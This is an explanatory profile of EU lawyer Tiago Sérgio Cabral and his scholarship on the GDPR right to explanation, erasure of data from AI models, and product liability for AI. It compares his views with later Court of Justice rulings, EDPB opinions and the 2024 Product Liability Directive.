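# Tiago Sérgio Cabral: career and work on EU data protection and AI law

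## Who is Tiago Sérgio Cabral, and where has he studied and worked?

Tiago Sérgio Cabral is a Portuguese lawyer and legal scholar who writes about how European Union (EU) law applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Since September 2025 he has worked as a legal and policy officer at the European Commission, the EU body that proposes legislation and oversees how member states apply it. His profile page at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists him as working in Directorate-General CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and as a member of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Incidents.

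Before joining the Commission, he spent about seven years in private practice, first in Lisbon and then in Brussels. Throughout that time, he also published as an academic affiliated with the University of Minho in northern Portugal. Nearly all of his writing dates from those years, so it reflects the views of a practising lawyer and researcher, not Commission policy.

### The law he works on

EU legislation consists mainly of regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so companies in Porto and Helsinki are subject to the same text, and people can rely on it in a national court without a national statute. A directive requires member states to achieve a certain result but lets them write their own laws to achieve it, so the details can differ between countries. Cabral's work mostly concerns two regulations, one on personal data and one on AI, and a directive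 on defective products.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applicable since May 2018, is the EU's main law on personal data. Most of its duties fall on the data controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. The data subject, the person the data are about, can ask to see them, have mistakes corrected, object to their use and in some circumstances have them erased. The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. It applies to an AI system only if the system involves personal data, so one that sorts steel plates by quality is probably not covered.

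The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI systems whether or not they use personal data, and sets stricter rules for riskier ones. It bans a few uses. High-risk systems are legal but subject to the heaviest duties, and Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment and law enforcement. For some lower-risk systems, the only duty is to disclose that they are AI, and most others are subject to almost no obligations. The duties fall mainly on the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and markets it under their own name, and to a lesser degree on the deployer, who uses a system professionally.

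As a student, Cabral considered, among other questions, whether an AI system counts as a product under the 1985 Product Liability Directive (85/374/EEC), whose drafters had physical goods in mind. The directive makes producers liable for damage caused by defective products. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the producer was careless. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces it for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

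### Three degrees from Minho

Cabral earned all his degrees at the University of Minho. He finished his law degree in 2017, then did a master's in European Union law, writing a long thesis on AI regulation dated October 2019. Alessandra Silveira, a professor of EU law at the university, supervised it. His CV on Ciência Vitae, the Portuguese national platform for researchers' CVs, gives the mark as 18 out of 20. Silveira later co-wrote with him, worked alongside him as an editor, and led the research projects he joined.

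He completed his doctorate in legal sciences, specialising in public law, in September 2025 and received "Muito Bom" (very good), the highest grade the university's rules allow. His thesis title translates roughly as "Challenges to personal data protection arising from the development and implementation of AI: interpretative synergies and potential conflicts between the GDPR and the AI Act". He had therefore been studying how the two regulations fit together for years when he moved to the European Commission, which had proposed both.

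Besides his degrees, he took a course on data protection at Nova University in Lisbon in early 2018, just before the GDPR began to apply. He then attended winter and summer schools on AI and robotics law at Sant'Anna in Pisa, at Leuven and at Kozminski University in Poland, and one on regulating data and AI at Leiden in 2024. He also holds certificates in European privacy law (2022) and privacy technology (2024) from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, the main professional body in the field. The technology certificate is less common for a lawyer.

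### From Lisbon to Brussels

His first listed post was in Brussels, where he worked on law and European affairs from May to August 2018 at the office that represents the Azores, a Portuguese autonomous region, before the EU institutions. He then joined Vieira de Almeida, a large Portuguese law firm, as an associate, and stayed until 2021. He wrote his master's thesis during this period, and its acknowledgements thank the staff of the European Commission's library.

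In 2021 he moved to Cuatrecasas, an Iberian firm, for about a year. In 2022 he stopped practising in Portugal and moved to the Brussels office of Hunton Andrews Kurth, an American firm, where he stayed until he joined the Commission.

According to his profile at Hunton, Cabral was an associate in the firm's global privacy and cybersecurity team. He advised clients on complying with the GDPR, transferring personal data across borders and responding to security incidents, and he often drafted privacy policies and procedures. AI regulation was one of several parts of his practice. The profile lists him as admitted in both Brussels and Portugal. Because it is advertising and names no clients or cases, it shows what kind of work he did but gives little evidence of how well he did it.

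### Research and teaching

Cabral has been a researcher at JusGov, Minho's Research Centre for Justice and Governance, since 2021. He also taught at the university as an invited assistant, a temporary post, in the 2021–2022 academic year. This is the only university teaching post on his CV, though Hunton also mentions guest lectures at the law school. For most of his career, then, he has done research alongside a full-time job in a law firm.

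Much of it was part of EU-funded projects that Silveira led. One is CitDig, a centre at Minho that studies digital citizenship and technological sustainability, where he was a member in 2023. Another is ENDE, the European Network on Digitalization and E-governance. According to CitDig, Tallinn University of Technology leads this consortium, and the European Commission funds it through Erasmus+, the EU's education programme. Its members study how governments move their services and decisions online, and how EU law should deal with the change. JusGov's *ENDE* gives the project's term as September 2023 to August 2026 and lists Silveira as its lead researcher at Minho. Cabral was a project expert in the Portuguese team, according to the author's note to his February 2025 blog post on AI literacy (Cabral, 2025).

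### Editing

His longest editorial commitment has been to *UNIO – EU Law Journal*, which Minho publishes twice a year and which is free to read. The journal uses double-blind peer review, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. According to its *Announcements*, a JusGov research group on EU law gives it scientific support. Cabral was managing editor from July 2020 to October 2024, a job that usually involves finding reviewers, chasing revisions and putting issues together. Since October 2024 he has sat on the editorial board, whose members normally advise on standards and direction rather than handle daily work.

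Cabral has also helped run and written for the journal's blog, *Thinking & Debating Europe*, which is for readers outside universities and the legal profession. CitDig's *Publicações* lists an October 2022 case note, written with Silveira, on the EU ban on keeping everyone's communications metadata to fight serious crime. In January 2025 he published a commentary on the blog about the EU Court of Justice's *Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck* judgment on police access to the data on a mobile phone. In the title, he calls the judgment a "failure" to balance privacy, data protection and the interests of law enforcement.

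From 2020 to 2025 he was also an analyst for EU Law Live, an online platform for news and commentary on EU law. This work is closer to legal journalism than to scholarship. The platform's news items are brief updates, while its network of analysts writes the "Analyses", which the University of Helsinki's *EU Law Live* describes as more in-depth examinations of the law. In 2021 Cabral published an early critical look there at the proposed AI Act, which the Commission had presented on 21 April that year, as his then employer VdA (Vieira de Almeida) reported.

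Cabral co-edited a commentary in English on the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which Minho's law school published in 2024. The Charter is the EU's bill of rights and protects both private life and personal data. A legal commentary explains a text article by article, usually with a different author for each, so its editors have to recruit contributors and make the chapters consistent. Nuno Piçarra, the Portuguese judge at the Court of Justice, presented the book at Minho on 29 November 2024. Cabral had edited before on a smaller scale, working with Joana Covelo de Abreu and Larissa Coelho between 2020 and 2022 on three volumes about digital tools for recovering debts across EU borders.

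His CV also lists him on the scientific committees of five outside journals. Members of such committees typically advise the editors or review manuscripts, but the CV does not specify how much he does for each journal. He joined the committee of the *European Data Protection Law Review* in 2021, those of the *Maastricht Journal of European and Comparative Law* and the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology* in 2022, and those of *Computer Law & Security Review* and *Technological Forecasting & Social Change* in 2025. He had published in the *European Data Protection Law Review* and the *Maastricht Journal* before joining their committees.

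### The master's thesis of 2019

Cabral's master's thesis contains early versions of most of what he later wrote about AI. The thesis, *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Cabral, 2019), is more than 100,000 words long and came about eighteen months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In the introduction, he describes a pleasant morning with a smart alarm clock, a fridge that orders orange juice and a self-driving car. He then retells the day with faked videos and a drone that mistakes "you" for a terrorist. He thought the question of whether to regulate AI was settled, and that the open questions were what to regulate and how.

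Part I covers the rules the EU might adopt for AI. It has a primer on machine learning, then a full chapter on how the EU makes law. That chapter is an odd choice for a thesis on AI, but he argues in the conclusions that citizens can trust AI rules only if they know how those rules are made and can take part. He wanted AI rules to go through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, must both agree. He also wanted more openness in trilogues, the negotiations in which those two bodies and the Commission settle a text. The rest of Part I covers the EU's preparatory documents and the policies of the United States, China, Japan and eleven member states, including the United Kingdom, which had not yet left the EU. He says the country chapters are mainly descriptive.

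Part II covers existing law and brings together three fields that lawyers often treat separately. The GDPR chapter is about 55 pages long, and roughly half of it covers the right to explanation, a data subject's claim to be told how an automated decision about them was reached. Product liability gets 23 pages. Six pages between the two cover the 2019 consumer directives on the sale of goods and on digital content and services. Cabral chose these laws because they apply to AI in general rather than to a single industry. He left out cybersecurity, intellectual property, workers' rights and medical devices for lack of space and time.

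Comparing the three fields let him look for gaps and inconsistencies between them. For example, the GDPR does not help a person harmed by an AI system that uses no personal data, and Cabral found that the 1985 Product Liability Directive differed from the new consumer directives in both concepts and scope. The consumer chapter is thin, though, and consumer law remained the least developed of the three fields in his later work.

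### Publications by date

The CV lists eleven journal articles, counting one working paper. Three of them appeared in UNIO, his own university's journal: two before he became managing editor and one in the year he took over. His best-known work on AI came out elsewhere. By their titles, his subjects arrived in this order:

- 2017: Two articles that have nothing to do with technology. One marks fifteen years of Portugal's drug policy. The other discusses the religious freedom of Jehovah's Witnesses through *Palau-Martinez v. France*, a case from the European Court of Human Rights.
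- 2018: An article with Rita de Sousa Costa on populism and the EU's "existential crisis", then his first on AI, "Robotics and AI in the European Union: opportunities and challenges". Both are in UNIO.
- 2019: The master's thesis, which brings in data protection, consumer law and product liability. In the same month he and Francisco de Andrade published a short post on liability for AI on the UNIO blog.
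- 2020: Three articles on subjects from the thesis: the EU's legislative procedure, the right to erasure ("Forgetful AI") and the fitness of the 1985 Product Liability Directive for AI. He also wrote a guide for data controllers who use AI, with Silveira.
- 2021: "AI and the Right to Explanation", a book chapter that, as JusGov (2024) reported, an adviser to the Court of Justice later cited. An article with Iakovina Kindylidi covers the information consumers receive about the sustainability of AI. The AI Act enters his work this year, in the EU Law Live piece and in a Portuguese article on what the proposal would mean for public bodies.
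- 2022 to 2024: No journal articles, in years when he was working at Hunton and writing a doctorate. He contributed to a chapter on the EU's response to the war in Ukraine (2022), wrote one on AI in the courts (2023) and co-edited the Charter commentary (2024).
- 2025: A working paper on the scope of the AI Act's literacy duty, the doctoral thesis, and *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems under the AI Act*, a critique of how the EU can amend the list of high-risk uses.
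- 2026: A book in Portuguese on data protection and AI, *Proteção de Dados e Inteligência Artificial*, which his CV listed as in press in January.

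## What rights does he say data protection law gives people over AI?

Cabral's work on the GDPR has concentrated on the right to explanation and the right to erasure. His fullest treatment of both is in his master's thesis. He also wrote a 2020 article on erasure and a 2021 chapter on explanation. According to VdA, the chapter is about whether people have a right to an explanation of AI-based decisions, and on what legal bases.

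He interprets the right to explanation broadly, in favour of the person affected. His interpretation of the right to erasure is more favourable to AI developers, because it leaves their trained models untouched. The EU Court of Justice has since come close to his view on explanation, but data protection authorities have been more cautious than he was about trained models.

### Which decisions the right covers

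Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR each entitle people whose data is processed to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, though no article contains the words "right to explanation". Article 22 restricts the same decisions, which are those based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A controller may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

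Article 22 covers decisions that are "solely" automated, but Cabral argues that human involvement does not always take a decision outside it. He asks who really holds the power to decide. If the supervisor cannot override the program, or does not understand it well enough to notice mistakes, Cabral considers the decision solely automated. Otherwise, a company could avoid Article 22 by having one employee approve a million results in bulk. The European Parliament had wanted the wording to be "solely or predominantly" but did not get it. Cabral thought that wording went too far because it would have covered decisions that a diligent, well-informed person had checked, and companies might then have seen no reason to pay for the checking.

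The effects also have to be serious. Cabral gives the example of a harmless app that uses your birth date and favourite colour to tell you which television character you are. Its maker does not have to explain the logic to anyone, provided it does nothing else with the data.

### From the system to the decision

Cabral's argument for a right to explanation starts with Article 13, which applies when a controller collects data from the person, before there is any decision to explain. At that point, the controller can only describe how the system works. Cabral wants that description to be useful, so he thinks it should cover the data the system will use, the factors that matter most and the right to human review. He also suggests standard scenarios, for example that a person with certain characteristics would get a certain score, and that this score would mean no loan.

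Article 14 covers data that the controller gets from a source other than the person. It gives the controller up to a month to inform the person, so the decision could come before the notice. Cabral expects this to be rare, since consent and contracts normally involve earlier contact, but he thinks that when it happens, the controller should generally explain the decision too.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, had already argued that Articles 13 to 15 create a right to explanation. Cabral largely agrees with them, except about Article 13. By his account, they argued that a machine learning model is deterministic, so a controller could work out and explain the decision as soon as it had the data. He accepts that this is technically possible, but objects that Article 13 requires the controller to give the information before the further processing,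 and that the system that collects the data may not be the one that makes the decision. A company might even use one model to choose which other model will assess a particular person.

Article 15 does not have this problem, because people usually use it after the decision. It gives them access to their data and to information about how the controller processes it. Cabral writes that if the information under Article 13 is "A", then under Article 15 it is "A + X", where X includes the reasons for the person's own result. He supports this with the GDPR's rules on compensation. Someone claiming damages has to show that unfair processing harmed them personally, and a general description of the system will not prove that. Before making this argument, he describes Amazon's attempt, from 2014 onwards, to build a recruiting tool. The tool learned from the company's past hiring to reject women, and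 Amazon abandoned the project. A woman rejected by such a tool would struggle to prove discrimination if she knew only how it assessed applicants in general.

He also cites the right to contest a decision in Article 22, which he says would be "no more than a placebo" if people didn't know the reasons for the decision. He thinks this right would imply a right to an explanation even if a court rejected his reading of Article 15.

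Cabral argues less convincingly that one decision is easier to explain than a whole system, because the controller need only name the factors that weighed most in that case. With deep learning, those factors are difficult to identify reliably. He partly concedes this when he says that the models with the most impressive results are also the hardest to explain, and asks the EU to fund research on the problem. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR and AI Act* criticizes legal debates for overlooking this difficulty.

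### The dispute over recitals

In the best-known opposing view, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR gives people only a limited right to be informed. They distinguished information about how a system works from the reasons for a specific decision, and information given before a decision from information given afterwards. They concluded that the GDPR did not guarantee people the reasons for a particular decision after it was made.

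The GDPR's wording provides a strong argument against a binding right to have an automated decision explained. Article 22 lists the minimum safeguards a controller must provide, and an explanation is not on the list. The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it, and they are not binding.

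Cabral accepts that recitals are not binding, and he disagrees with scholars who would give them some legal force of their own. He relies on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court held that a recital cannot justify departing from an article. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), it held that a recital may help to interpret a rule but cannot create one. He argues that Recital 71 contradicts nothing in the articles. "Meaningful information" and "suitable measures" are open terms, and recitals are most useful for interpreting such terms.

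He also explains the gap in Article 22 by saying that legislators had no need to repeat what Article 15 already required. He could be right, but they may equally have left it out on purpose. His explanation will mainly persuade people who already agree with him about Article 15.

### What the human reviewer has to do

The right to human intervention could become unworkable if every reviewer had to redo the machine's work. Cabral's example is the online theory test that EU rules require for flying some drones. A computer will probably mark the test. If many candidates ask for a human review, he does not think reviewers must re-mark every answer. They should look at what each candidate raises, such as a question with a second valid answer. Reviewers also need the power to change the result, enough knowledge of the program to spot errors, and the ability to request an audit if they suspect bias.

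His next example shows why he thinks explanations also help the reviewer. A video website uses an algorithm to enforce its ban on nudity and swearing. It rejects a video, and the uploader may lose income or even the account. If the site explains only how the system works in general, the uploader can object only in general terms, and the reviewer has to find the problem alone. If the site says the software detected a forbidden word at minute 1:56, the uploader can point out that the word is part of a message against bullying, and the reviewer can check the passage and approve the video.

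The example is persuasive but easy, because the software found one word at one moment. A credit score built from hundreds of variables may have no single detail like that to point to. Cabral's approach would also give a better review to people who are good at arguing their case. The EU's data protection authorities had said in guidelines that a reviewer should thoroughly assess "all the relevant data", and he takes this to mean mainly what the data subject brings up.

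### The Court of Justice's rulings

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 for the first time in *SCHUFA*, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) noted. According to the CJEU's judgment (2023), SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. The agency told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the decisions. The German court hearing the case saw that, on that view, she might not be able to get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the lender did not have the information.

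The Court solved this by treating the score itself as the decision. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, this applies where the third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to contract with someone.

Cabral had also wanted to consider more than who formally makes the decision, but his test depends on whether the lender's employee could understand and correct the score. Without the weights, the employee probably could not, so the lender would have made a solely automated decision and would have to provide an explanation it could not give. The Court's approach puts the duty on the agency, which has the information. The Court's phrase "draws strongly" is also closer to the Parliament's rejected wording, "predominantly", than Cabral would have liked.

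*SCHUFA* left open how much a controller has to explain. The CJEU addressed that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025, and that case is the better test of his thesis. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the authority enforcing that decision thought it had.

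The Court held that Article 15 gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. It cited recital 71 and said that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Cabral's argument is very similar and also uses the recital. In 2019 he wrote that he would be surprised if the Court required only general information about the system.

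The judges did not endorse everything he had proposed. They used Article 22 to explain the purpose of Article 15, so they did not need to decide whether Article 22 would be enough by itself. They also did not settle how much less a controller can say under Articles 13 and 14, before a decision has been made.

Controllers must explain even complex systems, but the Court agreed with Cabral that handing over the algorithm is not the way to do it, because most people could not understand a complex formula. Cabral wanted controllers to give the main factors and their weights. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press summary of the case, says that people must be able to understand which of their data the controller used and how.

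Trade secrets were the other main issue. Cabral had said that conflicts between secrecy and explanation should be resolved case by case, and that the controller should look for a way to explain without harming itself. He did not set out a procedure, but the CJEU requires a controller that claims secrecy to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access wherever it would reveal a trade secret.

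The AI Act now also contains a right to explanation, as Cabral had expected of any future AI law. Article 86, which Tech Policy Press quotes, entitles people to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

### Erasing data from AI

The right to erasure applies, for example, when someone withdraws consent or the controller no longer needs the data, with exceptions such as freedom of expression and legal claims. In the abstract of *Forgetful AI* (2020), Cabral asks whether a valid request extends to the training dataset, the trained model and the results of using that model on new data, and he answers for each in his thesis.

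Personal data used for training must be erased if the request is valid. Cabral worried about the consequences for developers. In one of his examples, a face recognition system works for a minority group because its training data include a small but sufficient sample of that group. Several people in the sample then ask for erasure, and the next version no longer recognises members of that group. The damage could be worse for a model that constantly updates itself from a database than for one that stays fixed until its developer replaces it.

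To limit the harm, he advises developers to keep large, varied datasets and to use as little personal data as they can. He also recommends relying on a contract instead of consent where possible, because the right to erasure is then narrower. For instance, a maker of self-driving cars could hire drivers to produce its data. This is sensible for cars, but a company that trains on text from millions of strangers has no contract with most of them. He suggests that regulators interpret the duty to erase without "undue delay" in a way that gives developers time to adapt their technology.

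He thinks the trained model can usually be kept because it is not personal data. He gives the example of a camera app that has learned from a million photographs to tell when people are smiling with their eyes open. Nobody could trace its rules back to a particular face. He also suggests that training can anonymise data, and that a larger dataset makes the model less likely to contain personal data. Norway's data protection authority took a similar view but made an exception for decision trees, which can retain some of their training data.

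The right to erasure applies to an AI system's results only if they contain personal data. A bank customer's credit score is personal data, so the customer can have it erased if the legal conditions are met. A finding that 55 per cent of voters support a policy identifies nobody, so the right does not apply.

His answer on models was reasonable for a smile detector, but it fits language models less well, because they can sometimes repeat passages of their training data, including people's names. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Authorities have to judge each model individually, and a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining those people's data from it, by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant.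 If the training was unlawful, an authority may in some cases order the developer to erase the model itself. Cabral's conclusion can therefore still be right for a particular model, but the developer has to be able to show it.

The Board is also more demanding than Cabral about the legal basis for training. Cabral thought a developer's legitimate interests would in most cases justify turning personal data into a model. The EDPB (2025) tells authorities to consider the effects on the people concerned, taking into account the kind of data, the context and possible later consequences. Authorities should also consider what those people could reasonably expect, and the Board notes that they may find it hard to understand all the ways a developer could use their data.

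### The doctoral thesis and the book

Cabral returned to automated decisions in his 2023 chapter on AI in the courts. The contents page of the book, *Inteligência Artificial no Contexto do Direito Público*, lists a section on the right not to be subject to such decisions. Only the titles of his doctoral thesis and his book on data protection and AI appear to be public, so their findings are unknown. Ciência Vitae lists the data protection book with the Lisbon publisher Quid Juris, but it did not appear to have been published by early December 2026.

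## What has he argued about liability for harm caused by AI?

In 2019 Cabral argued that the 1985 Product Liability Directive could not deal properly with AI and that the EU should replace it quickly. He wanted insurance schemes and compensation funds to pay most victims, with product liability as a fallback. The EU adopted a replacement in 2024 that fixes most of the faults he had listed, but it still relies mainly on manufacturers' liability and makes little use of insurance or compensation funds.

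He makes the argument at length in his master's thesis. His 2020 article in the *Maastricht Journal*, "Liability and artificial intelligence in the EU", also covers the directive's shortcomings and possible solutions, according to VdA.

In *Robotics and AI in the European Union*, Cabral (2018) began with the more general question of who should pay when a robot that learns from its surroundings does something its manufacturer could not foresee. If the manufacturer always pays, victims are well protected, but companies may develop the technology outside the EU. If the manufacturer pays only for harm caused by data it put in itself, victims lose protection and companies have less reason to build in safeguards. If users have to pay for harm caused by what they accidentally taught a robot, they might not want one.

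### Software as a product

The 1985 directive defines products as "all movables", plus electricity. Cabral thought this strongly implied that products had to be physical goods. Software that a device needs in order to work would count as part of the device, but AI that people use over the internet, such as a translation tool, would most likely be a service and fall outside the directive.

Cabral considered several theories that would have brought more software under product liability. According to one, software is tangible if it has tangible effects, as when malware cuts off a country's electricity. Another treats software that instructs a computer as a product and software that instructs a person as a service. He saw some merit in these ideas but rejected them because the 2019 consumer directives separate goods from digital content and services. He also disliked national solutions, although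 Greece, Lithuania, Estonia and the French courts already applied product liability to software. His first choice was a single good EU law, but he preferred a wrong but coherent approach to several good ones that conflicted.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles the question by including software in the definition of a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive still doesn't cover services themselves, but a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, counts as a component. Information is not a product, so the directive doesn't cover bad advice in an e-book.

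Cabral was right that this needed legislation, but the resulting law is broader than he seemed to expect. He had been open to separate but compatible rules for goods and digital services, and had complained that some theories stretched "product" so far that "service" lost its meaning.

### Defences for the producer

Under the 1985 directive, a producer escapes liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect when the product went into circulation. This is called the state-of-the-art or development risk defence. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of industry practice. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a regional journal in Manchuria, which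 a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to know about.

Cabral noted that the example suits AI well, since China publishes a great deal of AI research that is less accessible abroad. He also asked whether a small Dutch company should have to know about a paper in a small Portuguese journal. His main complaint was that each member state could abolish the defence. He wanted a clearer defence that applied throughout the EU, and he opposed abolishing it because companies might then hold back new products until they were certain nothing could go wrong.

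The European Parliament and Council did not adopt his proposal. They kept the defence and wrote the Court's test into the recitals, but states that already exclude the defence may continue to do so. Any state may also exclude it for particular kinds of product on public-interest grounds. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine states that are keeping the defence, including Germany. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore be liable for an undiscoverable defect in Finland but not in Germany.

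The later-defect defence has changed much more. It protects a producer that shows the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation. Cabral pointed out that a company could use it to avoid paying for its own faulty update, even though the defence was meant to cover problems that arise after a product has left the producer's control. He also saw that the defence could be useless to a producer if nobody can explain how an AI system reaches its decisions, because the producer may never be able to prove that the defect was absent at the start.

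Liability is harder to determine when a machine continues to learn. Cabral compared the question to nature versus nurture. A robot may behave badly because its learning system was defective from the start or because someone taught it badly. He had in mind Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist remarks in 2016. He wanted the law to take account of both the producer's updates and deliberate manipulation by users.

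Under the new directive, a manufacturer cannot use the later-defect defence for software or updates within its control, or for failing to supply updates needed for safety. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn when deciding whether it is defective. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. This is tougher on manufacturers than Cabral's proposal. If strangers exploit a defect in a household robot and it injures its owner, only the owner's own fault, not the strangers' part in the accident, can reduce what the manufacturer owes the owner.

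### Who taught the machine?

Cabral expected victims to have more trouble proving the causal link than the defect. But causation could be easy to show when a self-driving car hits someone on a pedestrian crossing, because a working car would not normally do that.

He also gave a harder example, in which an employer notices after a few months that its recruitment machine has started to discriminate against women. The producer would probably be liable if the bias came from the original program or its training data, but probably not if the machine learned it from the company's own interviewers, who tended to reject women at a later stage. Without a way to explain the machine's decisions, nobody can tell which happened. Cabral saw this as another reason to invest in explainable AI, besides the right to explanation.

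He was less certain about the burden of proof. He wrote that the law must either lessen the victim's burden or reverse it completely, but warned that a full reversal might be too heavy for producers at that stage of AI's development. Some member states had already made proof easier for victims, with the Court's approval, but he disliked the resulting differences between countries.

The EU chose to lessen the burden of proof. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction. Under Article 10(3), once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of the defect. Under Article 10(4), if a case is excessively difficult to prove, for example because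 of machine learning, the claimant has to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. Companies can rebut all these presumptions.

Cabral discussed both paragraphs in his February 2025 post on AI literacy. He thought that they might make it easier to sue producers, but that damage and causation could remain major obstacles. He doubted that courts would accept a link between a company's failure to train its staff and a product defect or a specific injury.

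In the recruitment example, the new presumptions might help a rejected applicant persuade a court that the machine was probably defective, and it would matter less who had trained it. She would still usually lose, because the directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. She would have to show another kind of damage that it covers, such as a medically recognised psychological injury, or sue under a different law. Cabral had wanted compensation for the emotional harm in this example, and arguably for lost earnings too.

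### What a victim can claim for

Under the 1985 directive, victims can be compensated for property damage only above €500, and only if the property is of a kind normally meant for private use and they mainly used it that way. Cabral thought the threshold made no sense once AI was part of everyday life. It was meant to prevent too many lawsuits, but the cost and stress of going to court already did that. He suggested a quicker and simpler procedure for small claims.

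He also wanted to reconsider the limit to private use, now that more people worked from home. He imagined a robot vacuum cleaner that destroys a small law office's library or a self-employed web designer's computer. He thought the law should most likely compensate both owners.

The difference between the two directives is clearest with a cheaper computer. Suppose someone connects a €400 laptop, used for both work and private purposes, to a smart charging dock made by another company. The dock's manufacturer sends out a faulty update that makes the dock deliver too much power, which destroys the laptop.

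Under the 1985 directive, the owner gets nothing for the laptop because €400 is below the threshold. Even if the laptop were more expensive, the owner would have to show that they had used it mainly for private purposes, and the manufacturer could argue that the dock was safe when it went into circulation.

Under the new directive, the owner can claim the €400. The directive sets no minimum amount and covers property used for both private and professional purposes. Because the manufacturer controls the update, it cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose later. A court might well treat the power surge as an obvious malfunction and presume that the dock was defective. The owner could also claim the cost of restoring family photographs if there was no free way to recover them, but not the cost of restoring work files.

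The example needs a separate dock because both directives exclude damage to the defective product itself. If the laptop's own update had destroyed it, the owner would have to claim for the laptop under other rules, such as consumer sales law. The new directive only partly solves Cabral's examples. The web designer can now claim if the computer also had some private use, but a library or computer used only for work is still excluded.

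### Insurance, funds and legal status

Cabral doubted that strict product liability was enough by itself, even after reform. By 2018 he preferred compulsory insurance because it was familiar from cars, would not overburden either manufacturers or users, and would encourage safer design through the prospect of lower premiums. The thesis develops the idea from a 2017 European Parliament resolution on robotics and adds compensation funds.

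With no-fault insurance, the victim would not have to prove a defect or when it arose. Cabral thought it would suit self-driving cars, medical robots and care robots. He admitted that it depends on insurers offering affordable cover, and he questioned whether Apple should have to insure against everything Siri might do. Some scholars feared that insured manufacturers would be less careful.

AI companies would pay into the funds, which would compensate people harmed by less risky systems or by products that no insurer yet covered. A fund could also cover open-source AI, so that victims would receive money without suing developers who had shared their work for free. Cabral did not decide whether for-profit companies or the state should pay for this coverage. He was confident that careful planning could overcome most objections, but he did not estimate premiums or contributions, so it is hard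 to know whether his scheme would have been affordable.

The new directive reverses his order, so victims first claim from the manufacturer or another liable company. If no one can be held liable or the liable companies are insolvent, Article 8(5) allows member states to use compensation schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue", but does not require them to create any. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for it, but someone harmed after downloading it directly may have nobody to claim from, a gap Cabral's fund could have filled.

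The Parliament had also raised the possibility of giving robots a specific legal status, which Cabral rejected "for now". An AI system with legal personality could in theory be liable itself, but it would have no money unless its producer, seller or user provided some. Insurance and funds could achieve the same result with less disruption. He added that AI at the time could not understand its actions or their consequences, and that member states mostly decide who counts as a legal person.

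He expected to revisit the question if AI passed, or came close to passing, the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. That now looks like a poor threshold, because chatbots can pass for people in short written conversations but still have no assets to pay a victim, so his practical objection holds.

### One directive, many national laws

Cabral wanted maximum harmonisation, under which member states could set neither stricter nor weaker rules than the EU's. He thought a regulation would be better still but politically unrealistic. Article 3 of the new directive largely requires maximum harmonisation, with exceptions such as the state-of-the-art defence.

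Cabral was right that the old directive's optional parts led to differences between national laws, but he overstated his criticism by calling it a minimum harmonisation directive. The Court of Justice had held in 2002 that it fully harmonised the matters it covered, except where it expressly gave states a choice. The new directive's recitals present the ban on stricter or weaker national rules as a reflection of the Court's case law.

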